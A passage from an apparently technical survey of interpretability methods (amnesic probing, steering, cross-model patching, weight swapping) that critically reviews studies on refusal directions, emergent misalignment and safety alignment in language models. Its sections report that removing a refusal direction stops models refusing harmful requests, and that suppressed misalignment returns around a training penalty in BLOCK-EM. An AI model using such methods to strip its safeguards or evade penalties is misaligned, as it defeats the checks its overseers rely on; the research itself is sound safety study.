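*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. It split a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for matching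 the probe and 1% for random ones.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing for use by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its task. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the removal is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

The dot product $h\cdot u$ is how far the activation $h$ extends along $u$. Subtracting $(h\cdot u)u$ from $h$ removes its component along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged.

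Removing one probe's direction may leave some of the property behind. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(s+n,\;n)$, where $s$ is the label (1 or −1) and $n$ is unrelated variation that affects both numbers. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so its direction is $(1,-1)$, rescaled to length 1. Removing that direction leaves $(n+s/2,\;n+s/2)$, from which a new probe can still partly recover $s$. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a new probe on whatever remains, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

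"Amnesic Probing" applied INLP to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word at each position. In the main experiment, the word itself was visible in the input, and BERT was right 94% of the time before INLP removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
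|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

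Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparison when guessing the most common label already gives 86% for names. Phrase boundaries are more convincing evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply a large effect of removal, because probes found them well, yet removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all.

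At the other end of the table, removal did a lot of general damage. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties. With INLP, for two of the three, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probes' directions, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used those two properties.

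A gentler method, mean projection, takes the difference between each class's average activation and the average of all the other classes, and removes only those directions. In the two-number example this direction is $(1,0)$, and removing it once leaves $(0,n)$, which contains no information about the label. In BERT, word-prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% after removing only 41 directions for grammatical relations, to 65.4% after removing 45 for the set of 45 parts of speech, and to 86.9% after removing 12 for the set of 12. Removing equally many random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use this information, but much less than the INLP results suggested. Grammatical relations also looked the most important under INLP, whereas the 45 parts of speech had the largest effect under mean projection. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave the same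 order as mean projection with smaller drops.

Amnesic probing can also show at which layer a model depends on a property. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about the 12 parts of speech harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so probe accuracy alone would not have shown that layer 3 was important.

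Later layers can also restore information that was removed from an earlier one. When the word was not masked, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only the information a linear probe can detect, and later layers can use what is left to make the property linearly detectable again. If removal at one layer has no effect on behaviour, the model may therefore still be using the property.

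### Two tests of a direction

Researchers who study a behaviour such as refusal usually take a single direction, often the difference between two average activations, and run two tests. Removal tests whether the behaviour needs the direction. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour:

$$h'=h+\alpha u,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the tests in these terms and extends both to several directions at once, since one may not be enough to control a behaviour.

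Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used both tests on refusal. Removing one direction reliably stopped ordinary chat models from refusing, with little effect on their general abilities, and putting it back restored refusal. In four reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removal also increased compliance with harmful requests, but the direction was harder to separate from general ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two operations and treats the results as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that refusal works through it.

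The best direction for a probe is usually not the best one to add. In the two-number example, a probe along $(1,-1)$ predicts the label perfectly, but adding that direction also shifts the second number, which is unrelated to the label. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions running from a near-optimal probe to the plain difference of means, and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction to add was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for a probe was.

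Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how widely two groups of activations were separated and how well adding the direction controlled the behaviour.

### Controls for removal and addition

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes, so the usual control for addition is a random vector of the same length. A random direction is a weak control for removal. In a model with 5,120-dimensional activations, it typically accounts for about 1.4% of an activation's length ($1/\sqrt{5120}$), so removing it changes almost nothing, and removing nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. A fairer control changes the activation by as much as the real removal does. The random control for mean projection in BERT has the same weakness, because directions between class averages probably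 account for more of the activation than random ones.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used two further controls for addition. One was a direction computed in the usual way from shuffled labels, and the other was a direction that disturbed unrelated predictions as much as the real one did. The tests covered seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in four chat models, and the real directions had much larger effects than the controls.

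Raj also measured how much the additions reduced general ability on three question sets. Raj chose the strongest addition that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit, then tested the same setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. The limit applied to the lower end of a confidence interval, so with 1,172 to 1,500 questions per set, some settings may have failed through sampling noise alone. Settings that passed could still impair abilities that the three sets don't test.

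Raj's main tests measured behaviour by how much probability the model gave to one of two prepared answers. The effects in these tests carried over unevenly to open-ended answers, so researchers also need to let the model write freely and have people or another language model judge the text. The judge should also score coherence, because a model that produces nonsense gives few harmful answers, and removing the direction can look like a successful repair when it has broken the model.

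Removal can break a model because zero may be an abnormal value for the component being removed. For example, if activations extend about 19 units along a direction for harmless requests and 21 for harmful ones, setting the component to zero takes both far outside their usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that removing the refusal direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, write nonsense. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a safer version,

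$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. If there are equally many harmful and harmless requests, every request in the example then gets a value of 20, which removes the difference between the groups without leaving the normal range.

A test can also miss an effect because the behaviour's rate is already at its minimum or maximum. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a reward-trained model gave no truthful answers in episodes with a rival, although a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly from its activations. Adding the probe's direction left the number of truthful answers at 0 out of 1,000 at every strength tested. This is good evidence that adding this direction did not make the model truthful, but the test could not have shown whether it made the model less truthful, because the rate was already zero.

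### The emergent-misalignment direction

A model with emergent misalignment behaves badly on topics far from the one it was trained on. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may claim that AI is superior to people. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to a direction in the residual stream.

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, a chat model with 48 layers, on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA on every weight matrix in every layer. A judge model scored the tuned model's answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted 18.8% of the answers as misaligned, meaning that they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For each layer, the researchers extracted a direction by subtracting the average activation over all the tokens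 of aligned answers from the average for misaligned answers.

Adding a layer's direction to the original chat model at that layer produced misaligned answers for layers 12 to 31. The middle layers worked best, with up to 50% of answers misaligned, the highest rate found in a search over layers and strengths. This is well above the tuned model's own rate, so addition can push activations further than fine-tuning did. The result therefore shows that the direction can produce misalignment, but not that the tuned model becomes misaligned in the same way. The range of layers also doesn't show where training changed the model, because a vector added at layer 12 affects every later layer too.

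To test removal, Soligo and colleagues used a model with much smaller changes, nine rank-1 LoRA additions in nine layers, and then tried the direction from that model on another tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Olmo 3.1 32B. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in both studies.

| Tuned model | Direction removed | Before | After |
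|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical advice, 9 LoRA additions | Each layer's own direction | 11.25% | 0% |
| The same model | A single direction | 11.25% | 1% |
| Qwen, extreme sports advice, 336 LoRA additions | A single direction from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Olmo, medical advice | Its own direction from layer 32 | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Olmo, medical advice | A direction from a model trained to write insecure code | 4.48% | 15.28% |

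The transfer from medical to sports advice is strong evidence that the two Qwen models rely on something in common. The sports model was trained on different data, fine-tuning changed far more of its weights, and the direction was found without using its activations or answers. Soligo and colleagues also found that directions from different misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8.

The Olmo results limit how far this applies. Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The format of the training data seems to explain part of the difference. When they rewrote a Qwen model's medical training data as code, keeping the content, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original. But Soligo and colleagues include a model trained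 on insecure code among those that share a direction, so the result may also depend on which model is fine-tuned.

Surprisingly, removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment. The direction was almost at right angles to the medical one, so removing it can hardly have affected the medical direction. The removal may have taken out something that restrained bad answers, or disturbed the model in some other way. A change in behaviour after a direction is removed therefore does not show that the direction represented that behaviour.

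A direction from the original model can also affect the tuned one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the tuned model along an honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The partial recovery does not establish this, since a direction that had rotated somewhat could still have an effect.

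### Style, content and other routes to the same behaviour

The difference between average misaligned and aligned activations includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of answers, such as tone, topic and length. For this reason, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) do not treat such a direction as a direct measure of misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, which traces attention heads that feed it. Soligo and colleagues showed the effect of topic by building a direction only from answers about gender. Adding it could make all of a model's misaligned answers sexist. Yet the directions they built from single topics had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, so topic and misalignment are hard to separate. Matching the two sets of answers for topic, format and length before averaging would help isolate misalignment.

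Surface features can also affect the behaviour researchers are trying to explain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), misaligned models appeared to recover quickly after a little training on good examples, but the effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. The models used to judge answers are another source of error. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their judge model's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60.

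Emergent misalignment is inconsistent across models. Every model that Soligo and colleagues tested became misaligned, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

A different direction can also produce the same behaviour. Soligo and colleagues trained a model with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector caused misalignment, but its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04. The changes the two directions caused in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, so their effects may partly converge.

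Soligo and colleagues then removed the difference-of-means direction from this model in three ways. Removing it from the LoRA vector reduced misalignment by 30%, although it made up only about 4% of the vector's length. Removing it from the residual stream at layer 24, where the LoRA vector is added, reduced misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer reduced it by 98%. The gap between 76% and 98% suggests that later layers can write the direction back after it is removed at one layer, so a test at layer 24 alone would have underestimated how much the behaviour depends on it.

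## Swapping activations between the original and the fine-tuned model

Unlike removing or adding a direction, cross-model patching doesn't require a researcher to find the direction first. The researcher copies activations from one model into the other while both process the same text, then measures how far the second model's output moves towards the first's.

### How a cross-model patch works

The model that supplies the activations is the donor, and the model that receives them is the recipient. A patch takes four steps:

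1. Run both models on the same input, record their outputs and save the donor's activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the recipient again, and overwrite its activations at that layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Compare the result with the two outputs from step 1.

As *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs, such as a sentence and a corrupted copy. The cross-model version runs two models on the same input, so the activations it swaps differ only because of fine-tuning.

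If $m$ measures the behaviour, for instance as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the effect of a patch after layer $n$ is

$$R_n=\frac{m_n^{\text{patched}}-m^{\text{recipient}}}{m^{\text{donor}}-m^{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the recipient now behaves like the donor.

The simplest patch overwrites the residual stream at every token position. This discards everything the recipient's first $n$ layers computed, so the result is a hybrid of the donor's first $n$ layers and the recipient's remaining layers. If the model is generating an answer, the patch must also cover each new token. Repeating the patch at every layer measures a hand-over depth, the depth from which the recipient's remaining layers can complete the donor's computation. After the last layer, the recipient contributes only its final normalisation and output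 matrix, so $R_n$ should end close to 1. A high value at layer 25 is therefore not evidence that layer 25 has a special role.

### A four-layer example

Suppose a model has four layers and its residual stream holds two numbers, $(a, b)$, which both start at 0. The output is $b$, where 1 means a refusal. When the fine-tuned model receives a harmful request, layer 2 writes $a=1$ and layer 3 copies $a$ into $b$. The original model does neither, and both models leave the stream at (0, 0) for harmless requests. The table shows what happens with a harmful request.

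| Patch after layer | Tuned model's state | Output of the original model with tuned states | Output of the tuned model with original states | Can a probe on the tuned model read $a$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Swapping tuned states into the original model makes it refuse only if the swap comes after layer 3 or a later layer. The tuned states contain $a=1$ after layer 2, but the original model has no layer that copies it into $b$. Swapping original states into the tuned model stops it from refusing if the swap comes after layer 2 or a later layer, because layer 3 then has only a zero to copy. A probe for $a$ also succeeds from layer 2. A study using the first method could therefore correctly report layer 3, and studies using the other two could correctly report layer 2.

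If fine-tuning had changed only one layer, both directions of patching would identify that layer. Here they differ because the behaviour needs two new steps in sequence. If the original model had already been able to copy $a$ into $b$, tuned states patched into it would have worked from layer 2. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cites a real case of this kind, in which cross-model patching showed that training on mathematics had strengthened the base model's existing mechanism for tracking entities.

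The order reverses when a backup layer can also write the behaviour. If layers 2 and 3 of the tuned model each write $b=1$ independently, patching tuned states into the original model makes it refuse from layer 2 onward, but patching original states into the tuned model stops the refusal only from layer 3 onward, because layer 3 can still write it after a patch at layer 2. Both directions are therefore worth running. *Representational Inertia* (2026) studies the second direction, patching the original model's activations into a tuned model at one layer, under the name "activation stitching".

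*Same Targets, Different Computation* also tests whether changes in the late layers depend on changes in the early ones. Write $M(\text{T},\text{O})$ for the behaviour of a hybrid with tuned early layers and original late layers, and so on for the other combinations. The test compares what the tuned late layers add after tuned early layers with what they add after original ones:

$$D=\big[M(\text{T},\text{T})-M(\text{T},\text{O})\big]-\big[M(\text{O},\text{T})-M(\text{O},\text{O})\big].$$

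In the first example, with the split after layer 2, $D=(1-0)-(0-0)=1$. The tuned late layers produce the refusal, but only when they follow the tuned early layers. With the split after layer 3, $D=(1-1)-(0-0)=0$, because the early layers now contain both steps.

### Patching only part of the state

A patch can also cover a single token position or a single component. A component patch replaces only what one layer's MLP or attention adds to the residual stream. In the example, the original model refuses when it is given only layer 3's contribution from the fine-tuned model, but not when it is given only layer 2's. Researchers can patch single attention heads in the same way.

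Patching one position often has no effect in the early layers, even when the behaviour depends on them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows this in a single model, run with and without an instruction not to use a certain word. In layers 0 to 17, replacing the state at one position with the state from the run without the instruction changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because information about the instruction still reached later layers from other positions. In cases where the model had avoided the word as instructed, the same patch raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

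Laubrock compared positions across the base version of OLMo 2 and its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version. The prompts contained an instruction, a textbook summary and some further tokens. The patches covered 12 layers between layers 2 and 32.

| Positions patched | Base model with SFT states | SFT model with base states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| The text, at any of the layers | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
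| Everything after the text, at layer 14 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

Swapping activations at the text never transferred the difference between the models, while swapping those after the text transferred all of it from about layer 12. Swapping activations at every position had nearly the full effect earlier, bringing the base model's score to −0.48 at layer 6, 95% of the way to the SFT model's. At layers 6 to 10, the instruction positions before the text accounted for 34% to 48% of the difference by themselves. A study that swapped only the activations after the text would have placed the change about six layers too late.

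At layer 14, both hybrids overshot their donors by about a quarter of the difference. In another comparison, swapping SFT states into a base model at layer 12 moved its score to −0.48, although the SFT model itself scored −0.04. Laubrock concludes that hybrids produce effects of their own. The recipient's later layers were not trained on such states, so they may respond in a way that neither model does. *Same Targets, Different Computation* lists related dangers, including poorly chosen measures and patches that activate pathways the model does not normally use.

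### The claim that alignment sits in one layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used cross-model patching to argue that training on human preferences works through a narrow band of middle layers. The study compared the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, with its Instruct version. It used 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, each with one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. The measure was the margin

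$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the Instruct model's, one layer at a time, and plotted the average change in the margin. The margin rose most in the middle layers, around layer 8, while early and late layers had little effect. Mixing the two models' activations raised the margin more as the Instruct model's share grew. Patching the base model's activations into the Instruct model made little difference. Random noise had almost no effect, and neither did patching the base model with its own activations, which leaves them unchanged.

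This curve does not look like a hand-over curve. If the patches covered the whole state, the late layers should have shown the full difference between the models in both directions. The patches may have covered only some positions, since the paper says only that they replaced "a single layer's hidden states". Alternatively, the two models' own margins may have hardly differed. Small effects in the late layers and in the reverse direction would then be expected, and the peak in the middle would be an effect of combining the models that neither shows by itself. The two unpatched margins would help decide between these explanations, but Chaudhury does not report them.

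The margin can also rise for a reason unrelated to preferences. It is calculated from log-probabilities summed over whole answers, so a patch that makes every token less likely lowers the longer answer's total more. If the preferred answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 60, lowering every token's log-probability by 2 raises the margin by 20. The result with noise is some evidence against this explanation, but it is puzzling, because overwriting a layer with noise should severely disturb both answers. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length would be a useful check.

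In a further test, using activations from the preferred answer raised the margin and using those from the rejected answer lowered it. Using the difference between the two also raised it. Chaudhury takes this as evidence of a directed reward signal. But any model's activations contain information about the answer it is reading. Repeating the test with activations from the base model itself would show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning.

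#### The regression

To find out which layers mattered, Chaudhury measured the length of the activation difference at each layer for every pair and used these 16 lengths to predict the effect of patching. The method was LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. With $X$ for the lengths, $Y$ for the effects and $w$ for the coefficients, it minimises

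$$\lVert Y-Xw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

Fifteen coefficients were zero, and layer 8 had a coefficient of −0.18. The paper presents this as confirmation that a single middle layer dominates.

However, the coefficient is negative, so pairs with a larger difference at layer 8 gained less from patching. This is odd if that difference carries the preferred behaviour.

The regression also uses only the size of each difference, as does the "linear probe" that the paper fits at each layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, both make the same prediction for two differences of equal size, even if one pushes the model towards the preferred answer and the other pushes it away.

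When predictors are highly correlated, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. The lengths at neighbouring layers are probably highly correlated, because the residual stream carries a change at layer 7 on to layers 8 and 9. With only 80 pairs, the regression needs repeating on many random resamples. If layer 7 or layer 9 often replaced layer 8, the single coefficient would be weak evidence that the behaviour is located at layer 8.

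#### The rank-4 reconstruction

Chaudhury also tested how much of the Instruct model's state the patch needs. Singular value decomposition rewrites a table of activations as a sum of components, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Patching only the top four components at layer 9 had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for it.

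The paper gives two figures for how much of the variance those four components retain: about 15% in the text and 0.986 in the table. They can't both describe the same quantity. The higher figure may include the average activation, which can dominate the total, while the lower one leaves it out. The result would be surprising if the components retain only 15%, but a patch that retains 98.6% should work much like the full one.

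The components also come from the Instruct model's activations rather than from the difference between the two models, so the largest ones may be shared with the base model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) has a better design for this question. It finds the main directions of the difference at layer 18 and replaces the base model's activations only along those. With 16 directions, the patched model reached about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A low-dimensional patch based on the difference raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%, while patching in a set of coordinates chosen in advance raised it only to 37.3%.

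The study still supports a fairly modest claim, that in one pair of models, activations from the Instruct version raised the base version's margin, most of all in the middle layers. It cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning, because it compares the base model with a finished assistant. Its main figure also labels the tuned model "DPO", while the method section describes supervised fine-tuning. Even a cleaner result would leave the location in doubt, because *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case in which evidence from editing activations looks strong but the localisation fails.

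### Layers that work in combination

Searching one layer at a time can miss a behaviour that depends on two layers. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in how models store instructions. They patched activations within one model at a time, and repeated the experiment on the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

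One prompt contained an instruction and a query, for example a request to name an animal's typical colour followed by the animal. A second prompt had the same query but a filler token in place of the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the activation at the instruction's last token into the filler's position, at one or two layers, and checked whether the model now favoured the right answer. They call these activations *instruction vectors*. The table gives the largest improvement found in each 1B model, measured by the change in reciprocal rank (1 divided by the answer's place in the model's ranking of tokens) and the change in the answer's raw score.

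| Task | Rank: base | Rank: SFT | Rank: DPO | Score: base | Score: SFT | Score: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | −5.42 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Give the comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −5.94 | 1.46 | 2.11 |
| Name the animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Can the animal fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.40 | 4.18 | 3.73 |

The base model's instruction vectors work at least as well as those of the tuned models when measured by rank, but much worse when measured by raw score. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank because a long vector can raise the scores of all tokens at once. They conclude that a base model can already build these vectors and that fine-tuning teaches later layers to use them to select the right computation. The rank figures support the claim about the base model, but the evidence for the claim about fine-tuning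 comes mostly from a separate analysis of attention paths in the 1B models, where different tasks used nearly the same heads in layers 0 to 3 and different heads in later layers.

The main claim is that instruction vectors are *superadditive*, meaning that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone. The clearest example is the flight task in the base model, where patching layers 4 and 8 together improved the rank measure by 0.17. No single layer made the list of the ten best combinations, where the lowest value was 0.05, so the separate effects of layers 4 and 8 add up to at most about 0.1.

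The paper's statistical test is much less convincing. It counts a pair as superadditive even when the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Pairs that include the last layer pass automatically, because no later layer can use what the patch puts at the filler's position. The reported p-values are around $10^{-200}$, but even if 200 yes-or-no results all agreed, the probability under a coin toss would be about $10^{-60}$. The test also covers only the ten best pairs for each task, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues picked using the same data.

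The query tokens plausibly use the instruction at several depths. A patch at layer 4 would supply the instruction for the next few layers, until the recipient's own processing of the filler token altered it, and a patch at layer 8 would supply it again. Linear probes identified the task from the activation at the instruction's last token with over 98% accuracy, but they can't show which layers have to supply that information together.

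### Where suppressed misalignment returns

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used patching in *BLOCK-EM* to find out how a model had got around a safeguard. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. About 40% of the tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original's.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause the misalignment and repair it. A new training run penalised the model whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. At a moderate penalty, misalignment fell to 21% with hardly any incoherent answers. With a penalty 100 times as strong, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs. In one model with a penalty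 between those two, it reached about 32% after two epochs.

The misalignment could have returned through layers 21 to 32, which the penalty did not cover, or through other directions in the first 20 layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this with two kinds of patch, both copying activations from the original model into the one where misalignment had returned.

The first patch overwrote activations only at the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, and then let the model generate its answer normally. Patches below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or above. The authors call this weak but consistent evidence that the early layers are responsible. Part of the pattern may come from the method. The model attends to the prompt at every layer while generating its answer, so a patch after layer 5 can affect that attention in 27 later layers, but a patch after layer 28 can affect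 it in only four.

The second experiment replaced the fine-tuned model's state at layer 20 with the original model's for each newly generated token. Nearly all of the computation behind the answer therefore ran through the original model's first 20 layers and then the fine-tuned model's last 12. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The late layers evidently cannot produce the misalignment from the original model's states.

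This rules out a bypass that lies entirely in the late layers. But layer 20 was the only layer patched in this way, and a similar patch at layer 31 would very likely have worked too, because it would have replaced almost the whole model. The result therefore shows that the behaviour depends on something the tuned model has written by layer 20, but not how much earlier it was written. It also does not show that the late layers contributed nothing. In the four-layer example, patching in the original states at layer 2 removes the behaviour, even though layer 3 also had to change. The reverse patch, from the tuned model into the original, would test whether the original late layers are enough to produce the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 during training, and misalignment still returned.

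Further evidence points to other directions within layer 20. A new search of the model in which misalignment had returned found 20 more features that could steer it. Their average effect was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the first set. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features from both searches during a long training run, misalignment stayed lower throughout.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

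Patching activations shows where information takes effect, but the weights that produced it may lie in any earlier layer. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights directly by copying parts of models that refuse harmful requests into matching models that mostly do not. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and the other based on Llama 3.1 8B with 32.

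They tested the hybrids only on harmful prompts that the refusing model had refused and the other model had answered. The first two columns below total the results from three benchmarks of 30 prompts each, and the last column comes from a larger follow-up.

| Weights copied from the refusing model | Qwen pair, refusals out of 90 | Llama pair, refusals out of 90 | Qwen pair, follow-up, refusals out of 100 |
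|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| All MLPs | 63 | 42 | 61 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 30 | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 2 | 44 |
| First five layers | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Middle five layers | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| MLPs of layers 8 to 11 | 20 | 3 | 13 |

The difference between MLPs and attention is large in both pairs. Some of the difference may be due to size, because the MLPs hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The MLPs also carried over unwanted refusals. In the follow-up, the hybrid with all the MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, and the attention hybrid refused 2. These prompts were chosen because the refusing model had wrongly refused them.

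The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and built up hybrids one block at a time, always adding the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In the Llama pair, however, that block alone produced only 3 refusals in 90, and on one benchmark no block produced any, so a secondary measure decided the order. In the Qwen pair's follow-up, the block produced 13 refusals, while the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, produced 11. Because the models' answers were sampled with some randomness, the original model might also refuse a few of these prompts on a second try. Running it again would show how many refusals to expect from chance. Layers 8 to 11 also lie below the middle of both networks, and in the follow-up the middle five layers did no better than the first or last five.

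Testing blocks separately misses most of the effect in the Llama pair. Its eight MLP blocks produced a total of 4 refusals across the 90 prompts when swapped one at a time, but 42 when swapped together. In the Qwen pair, swapping the blocks separately produced a total of 89 refusals, more than the 63 from swapping them all together. Zong and colleagues stress cases in which an extra block reduced refusals. In the follow-up, for example, adding the last block lowered them from 64 to 61. A drop that small could easily be chance, but the difference between 4 and 42 in the Llama pair is far too large for that.

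The half-network hybrids are also equivalent to whole-state patches, provided that the weights outside the layers hardly differ between the models. Copying the first half is the same as patching tuned states into the original model halfway up, and copying the second half is the same as patching original states into the tuned model there. The prompt selection puts the original model at about 0 refusals and the tuned model at about 100. For the follow-up, the formula from *Same Targets, Different Computation* then gives

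$$D=(100-24)-(44-0)=32.$$

About a third of the refusals therefore depend on tuned weights in both halves. In the Llama pair, the same calculation gives 58 of 90, or nearly two thirds, and the tuned second half has almost no effect without the tuned first half.

The finding about MLPs may be compatible with *How Alignment Routes*, which reports that refusal in twelve models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, depends on middle-layer attention heads that trigger later heads. Copying attention weights instead tests what the changes to attention can do without the changes to the MLPs. If the original model already had suitable heads and fine-tuning mainly altered what the MLPs supply to them, refusal would depend on those heads even though copying their weights restored very little of it.

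## How induction heads use what earlier layers wrote

A probe can show that a property is readable after layer 12, and patching can show that later layers depend on something at that depth, but neither method identifies the component that reads the property. Attention heads are obvious candidates because only they can move information between token positions. One kind, the induction head, is particularly well understood, and how it works explains how a change in an early layer can alter what an unchanged later layer does.

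### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ as the head receives it, then

$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_i=W_Kx_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vx_i.$$

The query $q_i$ determines what the head looks for on behalf of position $i$, the key $k_i$ determines which queries will find position $i$, and the value $v_i$ is what the head copies from there. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

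$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

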